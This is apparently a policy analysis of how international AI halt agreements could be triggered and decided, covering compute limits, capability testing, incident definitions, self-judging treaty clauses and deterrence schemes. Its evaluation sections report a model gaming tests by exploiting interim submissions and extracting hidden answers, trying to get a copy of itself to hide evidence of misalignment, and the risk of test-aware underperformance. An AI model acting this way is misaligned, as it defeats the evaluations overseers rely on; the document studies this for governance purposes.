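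The post-training limit also leaves a gap because it applies to each run, and neither the definitions nor Article IV has an explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. The EU, by contrast, counts the cumulative total. A developer could request twelve successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, which together exceed the ceiling for a whole new model. Inspectors have to approve each run and could refuse, but their refusal would then rest mainly on judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

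### How a fixed limit ages

A compute limit caps the effort that goes into a model, while the ability that a given effort buys keeps growing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If training efficiency rises g-fold a year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves as much as a run today of

C × gᵗ FLOP.

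With g = 3, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, because 3³ = 27. With g = 6, it would match a run that takes about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than 200 times the legal limit. The sixfold rate is only an illustration, but progress is uneven. By one estimate in the MIRI paper, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

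To keep the ceiling equally strict at the slower rate, the parties would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. That would conflict with the draft's rule allowing states to leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster performs 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it could exceed the new ceiling within a month. If the parties also divided the permitted cluster size by 27, the limit would be 0.6 of one H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would equal roughly two to six of those computers, and inspectors would have to monitor people who owned that few.

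Article VIII of the draft is meant to slow g. It restricts research that would bring general-purpose AI closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, and it limits monitored runs to techniques from an approved list. If these restrictions hold, the ceiling will go out of date slowly. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Under their proposal, enforcement would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This is much harder than counting chips, and a state that suspected its rival of cheating on research would have little to measure.

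### Staying below the limit

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways a developer can obey a limit and still end up with a dangerous model. The developer can use more computing after training, by letting the finished model reason at length or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. It can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and gains similar abilities with much less computing. It can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 5 × 10²² FLOP, half of MIRI's post-training limit, although inspectors would still have to approve the run.

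*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports restrictions on large training runs but calls them imprecise, and predicts that substantial danger will come from post-training and the use of existing models. It says the restrictions could still make a tense international race somewhat safer.

A cruder way to evade a compute limit is to hide the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals. They argue that monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips can work even under a low limit, but that finding hidden facilities becomes intractable as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a little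 over three weeks.

Sales records and informants help to locate AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million. It focused on large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better. Still, a halt clause is of little use against a training run that nobody has found, and lowering the computing limit to catch more dangerous models makes cheating easier.

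### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold measures something closer to the danger than a computing-power threshold does, but testers need at least a partly trained model to check it. Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body can ask for copies of a model saved during training. Scholefield and colleagues want government institutes to test models at agreed intervals during development. Developers now test their own models, and government institutes and private groups also test some of them.

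METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, is one of those groups. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. An agreement could, for example, order a halt for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol put exploits into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on how the testers treat such attempts.

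| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Whether Sol crosses the threshold therefore depends on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and even the lowest figure's interval includes 24 hours. METR's test suite has hardly any tasks of the relevant length, with only five of 228 running to 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

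METR's standard rule would also cause a problem in a treaty because it counts a cheated task as a failure. A model that cheats more therefore gets a shorter horizon, which helps it stay below the threshold, even though cheating ought to worry an inspector. Drafters could address this by making a high rate of cheating a separate reason for further inquiry.

METR relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. This seems a sensible use of the evidence, but a numerical trigger is supposed to replace this kind of expert judgement. If an agreement used the number, it would have to specify in advance the tasks, the scoring rule and how to treat wide margins of error. Otherwise a tester could clear one country's model and stop another's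 even if their raw results were identical.

### Models that recognise a test

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions that safety arguments based on such tests often rely on. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in the tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The second is that testers will see precursors of a dangerous ability before the ability itself. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would undermine both assumptions.

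Sol's known cheating was aimed at raising its scores, not lowering them. But METR also observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told it about attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend). METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt and that OpenAI caught it. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. To tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't give them. If this is right, a clean test result will become harder to interpret as models improve.

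Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, but for a different reason. They prefer a compute limit because capability tests cover only the dangers testers have thought of. They would use broad tests of ability to decide when to tighten the limit.

### Tests that would convince a government

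Luca Righetti is more worried that a model will pass a test and nobody will act. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, he argues that a model that fails a typical test is probably safe, while a model that passes is not clearly dangerous, because even a real ability may fall well short of what an attacker needs. This does not contradict the usual warning that a failure proves little, which is about whether a score reflects a model's true ability.

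His example is biology. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that leading models answered difficult questions as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and internet access. This result doesn't show that a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work. In another group's tests, models were much worse than a PhD-level researcher at fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Righetti expects that models will eventually pass tests of this kind too, and that many decision-makers will still find the evidence too flimsy to justify a pause.

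He recommends a randomised trial instead, which might give non-experts $50,000 each, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. He admits that people would argue over who counts as a non-expert and whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should cause alarm. One reader of the post asked what would follow if both groups did well. The threat would then be serious, but halting the model would do little to reduce it.

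A trial like this is much too slow to start an emergency halt, but it could inform the decision to lift a provisional halt started by a quicker test. Righetti also says that experts and governments should agree in advance on which results would justify costly action. That advice would be useful to treaty drafters even if nobody ran his trial.

### Incidents

An incident trigger depends on something that has already happened, so it requires less guessing about what a model might do. The developer usually finds out about an incident first, from its own monitoring or from users. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and they want companies to be required to report incidents and citizens to have a way to report them.

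Laws and policies differ on whether an event must cause harm to be covered. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could.

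California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, has a shorter list of "critical safety incidents". It includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the file of its parameters), but only if someone dies or is injured. The only incident on the list that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

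Four invented cases show how far these definitions diverge.

| Event | EU | OECD | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's medical advice leads to a patient's death | Serious incident | Incident | Probably not covered |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt yet | Probably not covered | Hazard | Not covered |
| A frontier model in ordinary use hides its actions from its developer, without causing harm | Probably not covered | Hazard | Covered if catastrophic risk is materially greater |
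| The same model does this in a test designed to provoke it | Probably not covered | Arguably a hazard | Not covered |

The second and third cases matter most for an emergency halt, because there may still be time to prevent a disaster, and the EU's definition probably misses both. This is a minor flaw in a law about reporting harm, and neither the EU nor California wrote its definition to trigger an international halt. But if negotiators copied the EU's wording into a halt clause, the clause would usually take effect only after people had died. Negotiators haven't yet had to choose a definition, because the US-China incident channel has no public one.

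At the other extreme, Miotti would have states report any evidence of dangerous AI development, insights about dangerous capabilities and suspected breaches of the treaty. These reports would include the early warnings but also much else, so it would not be sensible to order a halt after every one.

The easiest way to evade an incident trigger is to avoid looking for incidents. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more of them and, if it is honest, report more. The number of reports therefore depends on how carefully a developer looks as well as how dangerous its models are, and a treaty that stopped a training run after a set number of reports would punish the most careful laboratories first. It makes more sense for a report to start an inquiry, and for concealing an incident to carry heavier consequences than reporting it.

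### Lists, tiers and presumptions

One way to combine these measures is to add a catch-all to a numerical limit or list. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission treat a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computing power used. A similar clause in a treaty would let officials apply it to a distilled model that fell below the limit. It would also bring back the discretion that the limit was meant to remove, although published criteria would make officials' decisions easier to challenge than if they could act on concern alone.

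Another way is to use tiers, where the lower tiers lead to an inquiry and the top tier leads to a halt. Scholefield and colleagues treat compute limits as an "initial filter" for finding models that need closer study. A threshold that only starts an inquiry can be low, because a false alarm does little harm. For example, a treaty could send inspectors to every run above 10²² FLOP, require a second team to repeat any test with alarming results, and allow a halt only if both teams agreed. MIRI's draft also has tiers, but it sets no measurable trigger for pausing a monitored run, and states would argue about when to pause one.

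The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, restate the rule that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument if the developer fails to demonstrate this. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, whose engineers know the model best. A similar presumption would close the gap in the conditional treaty of 2025, under which an institute that is unsure has no basis for a pause.

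Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft is much harsher. It presumes that unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits aims at superintelligence, because inspectors can estimate how much computing a laboratory has used but cannot prove what it intends. The article has no procedure for rebutting this presumption, so it applies equally to a secret military project and a university that miscalculates and overshoots by 5%. This is a serious defect, since the presumption can help to justify an attack as a last resort. Drafters could give the developer a few days to show that it made a mistake, while keeping the run stopped.

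The presumption applies to everyone who breaks the limits, which should reduce selective treatment. But the Technical Body may authorise exceptions, even above the ceiling, for activities that the Director-General considers safe, and either superpower can veto these exceptions. A superpower could therefore favour its own companies by allowing their exceptions and vetoing those of its rival's companies, without ever disputing a halt. Requiring the Body to publish each exception and its reasons would make such favouritism easier to detect.

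### Who can change the number

A small change to a compute threshold can change which developers it stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an American one. On those estimates, a ceiling of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped only the American model. The rule would appear neutral, and its supporters could probably justify it on technical grounds.

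In MIRI's draft, changes to the thresholds come from the Technical Body and any Council member can veto them, except under the Director-General's thirty-day emergency power. The Body may test new models to help it set the limits, but the details of the results stay secret unless the Director-General finds that releasing them is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. There are good security reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report on a dangerous ability might help someone reproduce it. But it also means that outsiders could not check whether a new limit followed from the evidence.

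Under Miotti's proposal, the parties would review the ban threshold at a conference in Geneva at least once a year. A future agency would adjust the threshold and could lift it on compelling evidence that developers can build human-level AI safely. The proposal doesn't specify who prevails if the conference and the agency disagree. Scholefield and colleagues would let the government institutes set the threshold, and they report a view that it should be revised as often as every couple of months.

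A compute limit gets looser in practice if nobody revises it. A veto over revisions therefore favours the state that wants weaker limits, because it only has to block each proposed cut.

The drafts mostly expect thresholds to fall, but political pressure in the EU has been to raise one. France and Germany wanted a higher figure than 10²⁵ FLOP to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. There was a case for raising it, since it dated from 2023 and more and more models were passing it. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although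 observers expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A legal power to revise a threshold quickly therefore does not guarantee a quick revision, and governments may use a revision to help their own industry.

A formula could remove some of the bargaining over revisions to the computing limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than the previous best. If a new model needed half as much, the limit could fall by half without a new vote. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which tests to use, and that current tests are imprecise enough to require a large safety margin. States would still argue about the tests, but they could do so when they signed the agreement, and a government that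 later wanted a special limit for its own companies would have to openly request an exception to the formula.

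## Clauses that let each state judge for itself

A self-judging clause lets a government declare an exception instead of requesting one. It uses phrases such as "if it decides" or "which it considers necessary", where an ordinary clause would say "if" or "necessary". In an AI agreement, such wording could let a state ignore a halt, leave the agreement or stop a rival's project, and a good argument for one of these powers may not support the others.

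### How far a tribunal can look

Under the strongest reading of a self-judging clause, the state's decision is final, and a tribunal can only record that the state has used the clause. Under a weaker reading, the tribunal can check for good faith by asking whether the state honestly holds its opinion and whether the measure is plausibly connected to the danger, but not whether the opinion is correct. If the clause doesn't refer to anyone's opinion, the tribunal examines the facts for itself.

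Two judgments of the International Court of Justice show that a treaty's wording can determine how far a state may judge for itself. In 2003 the Court reviewed American attacks on Iranian oil platforms under a treaty that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The treaty did not say "which it considers necessary", so the Court itself decided whether the attacks had been necessary, and found that they had not. In 2008 it reviewed France's refusal to send Djibouti a criminal case file, under a convention that let a state refuse if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court left that judgment largely to France, provided it acted in good faith. France lost only because it had not given its reasons, which the convention also required.

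### "Which it considers necessary"

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, probably has the best-known self-judging clause. Under Article XXI(b), a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

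A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on these words in 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia. In 2016 Russia had required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter its territory through Belarus, under seal, and had banned some of them from crossing at all. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), concedes that the grammar allows "which it considers" to govern the whole clause, including whether an emergency exists. But it rejects that reading because the listed circumstances are meant to limit the state's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the state also decided whether they existed. The panel applied all three degrees of review to different parts of the clause.

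| Question | Who decides | What the panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state act during a war or other emergency? | The panel | The facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | Good faith |
| Does the measure protect them? | The state | Minimum plausibility |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state | Nothing |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain which interests are in danger.

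Russia explained very little. It said it could not disclose some information, and instead asked the WTO panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict, and it ruled in Russia's favour.

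The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. An AI agreement should not copy that rule, because a state could cause a crisis with its own model and then cite that crisis to justify ignoring a halt.

The good-faith test was easy to pass. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, find obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and doubt that the restrictions were plausible as security measures. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were an immediate response to a trade agreement between Ukraine and the EU, but it treated that agreement as part of the same breakdown in relations. A state with both commercial and security motives can therefore pass the test, and nearly every government with a frontier AI company has both.

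### The steel tariffs and the American reply

The requirement of a real emergency proved harder to meet in 2022, when panels ruled on United States tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The United States had introduced them in 2018 on national security grounds, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had complained. 小林 explains in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* that the panel in China's case rejected the American claim that the clause is wholly self-judging, and held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity. The panel concluded that the United States had not imposed the tariffs in time of war or other emergency, and recommended that it bring them into line with its obligations (WTO, 2022).

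The panel also found that the United States had exempted products from Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea without giving every other member the same advantage. The exemptions show how a state that judges for itself can describe a danger in terms of a product and then act on it country by country, as it could with AI models. They don't prove that the security claim was insincere, because a government may have good reasons to prefer suppliers it trusts.

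The Office of the US Trade Representative said on the day the reports came out that the WTO cannot review issues of national security, that this had been the American position for over 70 years, and that the tariffs would stay (USTR 2022). The United States appealed, which put the cases on hold indefinitely because the WTO's appeals body has no members, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

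The United States bases its legal argument on grammar and sovereignty. It reads the phrase "which it considers" as covering everything that follows, including the existence of an emergency, according to IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023). USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) claims that states had an inherent right to protect their essential security before they joined the WTO, and never agreed to let anyone review how they use it.

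In March 2026 the United States asked the other WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the clause. Each member would decide for itself whether an emergency existed and whether its action was necessary, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. In the proposal, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the United States calls litigation over essential security futile because no ruling will change a government's mind about it. The members do not appear to have adopted the interpretation. In May the American ambassador said he was disappointed that they had not delivered on key outcomes at that spring's ministerial conference, according to USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026).

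The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), which contains this proposal, opposes another self-judging rule, under which any WTO member can declare itself a developing country and claim easier terms. The paper says that this makes no sense today, that self-declaration has badly damaged the organisation's ability to negotiate, and that members should agree on objective criteria. The United States would presumably answer that security is different, but its objection shows that it recognises the problems self-judging rules can cause when other states use them.

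An earlier American paper, from December 2024, suggests a compromise, according to IELP Blog. The state would still make the security judgement, but a member that loses trade could seek a rebalancing through a type of claim that doesn't require a breach of the rules. An AI agreement could similarly let a state refuse a halt on its own judgement but require it to give up some benefit, such as shared access to chips. This would discourage frivolous refusals, although a state that expected to win the race to superintelligence would gladly give up the benefit.

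If an AI agreement copied Article XXI, every halt would be optional under the American reading. Under the 2019 panel's reading, a state would need an emergency to refuse a halt, but "heightened tension or crisis" could describe relations between the United States and China for years at a time. A narrower clause could require the state to name an armed attack or a specific breach by another party.

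### "Extraordinary events" and North Korea

Under Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a party may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice that states the events. The treaty gives no court or committee the power to reject the party's reasons.

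North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise and a demand by international inspectors to see two undeclared sites. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and Russia, the states that keep the treaty's official documents, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

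On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had only suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal, which had one day left to run. This time it cited American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At their conferences, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

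The demand for an inspection was part of the treaty system's normal work, but Article X still let North Korea treat it as an extraordinary event. The other parties could dispute this, but they had nobody to rule on it. The 1993 notice period did give them time to negotiate, and this worked for almost ten years. An AI agreement could keep this benefit and prevent a state from resuming an old notice with only a day left by stating that a suspended notice lapses, so that a state that changes its mind must start the full notice period again.

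The United States used nearly identical words to North Korea's when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It said that the treaty hindered it from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake, but nobody claims that the United States is still bound. The two withdrawals differ in important ways, since the American one came with the required notice and followed no accusation of cheating. But when no one has the authority to judge a state's reasons for leaving, its power and reputation can easily determine whether others accept those reasons.

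### Four months to leave an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) proposes a similar exit for AI. Finke imagines an agreement to limit training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, while some states with weaker but real AI capabilities stay outside. A signatory could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside state has acquired enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and is just starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories should be free to respond in time to stay ahead. He uses the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre, which took about four months, rather than the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one, which takes 12. Compared with 86 other international agreements, four months is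 at the 28th percentile of notice periods, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

His reasoning fits into a simple condition. If b is the rival's building time and d is how long the signatories take to notice the construction, a signatory is free by the time the site opens if

notice period ≤ b − d.

If construction takes four months and the signatories notice it immediately, the notice period can be at most four months. If they notice only after two months, the limit falls to two months. If construction takes 12 months and they notice after two, the limit is ten months. Finke says his figure assumes that construction times stay as they are and that the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict the rival's growth in computing power. Better monitoring of chips would therefore justify a longer notice period.

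The four-month notice period for withdrawal also limits how long any halt can bind an unwilling state. A government that objects to a halt order can give notice the same day, wait four months, and restart the training run as a non-member. The agreement could bar a state from withdrawing while it is under a halt order, or keep the order in force after the state withdraws. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, under which a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. A great power might refuse to accept such a rule, or accept it and later break it.

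Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the controversial withdrawals from the nuclear and missile treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty is weak support for this, because after its initial term any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did so. Without a withdrawal clause, a state that has lost faith in an agreement may also cheat. Finke acknowledges this risk, warning that too little room for sovereignty makes violations more likely.

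### Holding a key to the other side's chips

Withdrawal frees only the state that leaves, but some proposals would also let each state stop its rivals. Finke briefly describes these as arrangements in which the signatories collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. His own proposal assumes that no such system exists, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

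A small secure circuit in each AI chip would let the chip run only while it had a valid licence. The licence would expire after a set period, such as a week, and every keyholder would have to sign the new one with its own secret key. If any keyholder declined, the chips would slow down or stop when the old licence expired. Engineers would have to make the circuit very hard to remove or fool, and each state would have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in it.

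A state with such a key can order a halt without a vote or the agreement of inspectors. It doesn't need to claim that a trigger condition is met, so the halt is self-judging in the strongest sense. The rival's key restrains it. If the United States stops China's chips, China will probably stop US chips within the hour, and both will lose. This deters selective halts, at least between states that depend on AI to a similar degree. A state with few AI chips would lose little in the exchange and could threaten a halt to extract concessions on other issues.

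False alarms also add up. If each of m keyholders has an independent chance p of withholding its key in any month, the chance that at least one of them does so within t months is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × t).

If we assume, for illustration, that each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of withholding its key in any month, the chance of a stoppage within a year is 21% with two keyholders and about 70% with ten. Requiring several keyholders to withhold their keys at once would lower the risk, but no state could then stop the chips on its own judgement.

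### Sabotage as a self-judged halt

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, would let states stop each other's projects without any treaty or special chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the idea. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power can ignore a rival's bid for superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally with physical attacks. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation.

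Under MAIM, each state establishes the facts and decides for itself whether the trigger condition has been met. That condition is a rival's destabilising bid for dominance, which is a very broad standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises a more specific point, the "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement and improve very quickly. But since companies already use AI for much of their research, states could easily disagree about whether a given project had reached that point.

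Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence that MAIM's name invites. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project it may not see clearly. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states could overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a deterrent needs a red line that both sides can recognise and that leaves enough time to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation, warned that sabotage could escalate.

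Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyse a closely related scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage. They credit it with slowing AI development without much cooperation, but rate its risk of war as high. They also point out that an AI project has to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch its progress and sabotage it. Large chip clusters make both watching and sabotage fairly easy now, but this could change. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and favour an internationally coordinated halt instead, but their point about security doesn't depend on that preference.

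Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics later in 2025 in an essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They mainly argue that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to organise the deterrence than to let it develop by accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already suggested ways to do this, including agreeing on how far each type of response may go, building data centres away from cities and allowing some mutual inspection.

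The reply gives good reasons to think that states will make such threats, but much weaker reasons to think that they will judge their rivals' projects correctly. A state in second place may find a rival's safe and successful model almost as alarming as an uncontrolled one, so states that decide for themselves when to sabotage would tend to stop whoever is ahead. The more they rely on mutual inspection and agreed limits to correct this, the more MAIM becomes the kind of agreement it was supposed to make unnecessary.

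### Whose survival

The usual case for self-judgement is that no state will let others decide matters of its own survival. A great power would refuse to sign an agreement that required this, or would break it when its survival was at stake, so writing the exception into the text is more honest. This argument assumes that the state can recognise a threat to its survival, that it will not invent one for lesser reasons, and that the decision mostly affects that state.

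The record partly supports the second assumption. The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The 2019 WTO panel noted that members had generally shown restraint, using the emergency exception mostly for armed conflicts or acute crises. States may hold back because they don't want to give others the same excuse. The steel tariffs suggest that this restraint can fail when a country with a large economy no longer worries that others will copy it.

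The objection to these clauses is that a condition one party can declare met constrains nobody. The 2019 panel reasoned in much the same way when it refused to make a member's obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member". But other pressures besides an outside judge can hold a state to its promise. A duty to give notice and reasons delayed North Korea in 1993, and the prospect of retaliation can restrain a state that no court can reach. These pressures work much less well on a government that thinks it is a few months from a decisive advantage.

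When applied to AI, the survival argument's weakest assumption is that a state's decision mostly affects that state. If an uncontrolled model could endanger everyone, a government that ignores a halt to protect its own survival is also deciding for its neighbours. So is a government that sabotages a rival's data centre or withholds its key. Triggers that let a few states impose consequences on another have the same problem, as when Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. The survival argument therefore supports a self-judged right to leave much better than a self-judged right to stop others. If the United States can refuse to let China judge when American survival is at stake, China can raise the same objection to a halt that the United States orders on its own authority.

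## What makes a deciding body neutral

If neither Washington nor Beijing will let the other decide when a halt is necessary, an agreement has to give that decision to another body. Drafters tend to call such a body "independent" without explaining what would make it so, and people use the word for two different qualities.

### Impartial and independent

A neutral body needs members who are both impartial and independent. They are impartial if they have no stake in the outcome, and independent if nobody can reward or punish them for their decision. A founder who has left an AI company but kept a large shareholding is independent, since ministries and employers can't do much to him, but a halt would cost him money. A university scientist with no shares may be impartial, but a ministry that pays for her laboratory could pressure her. Nobody can inspect members' motives, so the practical way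 to judge neutrality is to look at how the body is set up.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Parties with opposed interests have to agree, and terms are fixed | One interested government picks them and can drop them |
| Who pays? | Fixed dues, agreed years ahead | Yearly gifts, or fees from the company under test |
| Where does the information come from? | The body enters sites and runs its own tests | The developer or its government chooses what to send |
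| How narrow is the mandate? | "Did the model copy itself in this test?" | "Is the risk acceptable?" |
| Does the body publish its reasons? | Reasons, votes and dissents | A bare conclusion |

A fact-finder should do well on all five. A deciding body is a harder case, because weighing lost medical research against a small chance of catastrophe is a political choice, and people who make political choices normally answer to those who live with the results. If a council were independent of every government, many states would call it unaccountable, with some justification. So it makes sense to demand the strictest neutrality from the people who establish the facts, and to ask mainly that the deciders explain their decisions.

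This division only works if the deciding body has a real choice. If an agreement requires the council to stop any run that fails a test, the testers in effect make the decision, and a government that wants to change the outcome will try to influence them instead of the council.

### Government safety institutes

The network of safety institutes in the conditional treaty of 2025 would be both fact-finder and deciding body. But each institute belongs to a government, which pays its staff and can rewrite its mandate. In June 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it, among other tasks, the job of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The staff may well run honest tests, but it is hard to imagine them voting to stop an American training run while a Chinese one continues.

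Secrecy makes the problem worse. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers at Oxford think an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests, which need security clearance and access to a model's inner workings, only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to recognise each other's results, so in the cases that matter most, the American institute would examine American models and everyone else would rely on its findings. Fair voting in the network wouldn't help much if one interested party had supplied all the evidence.

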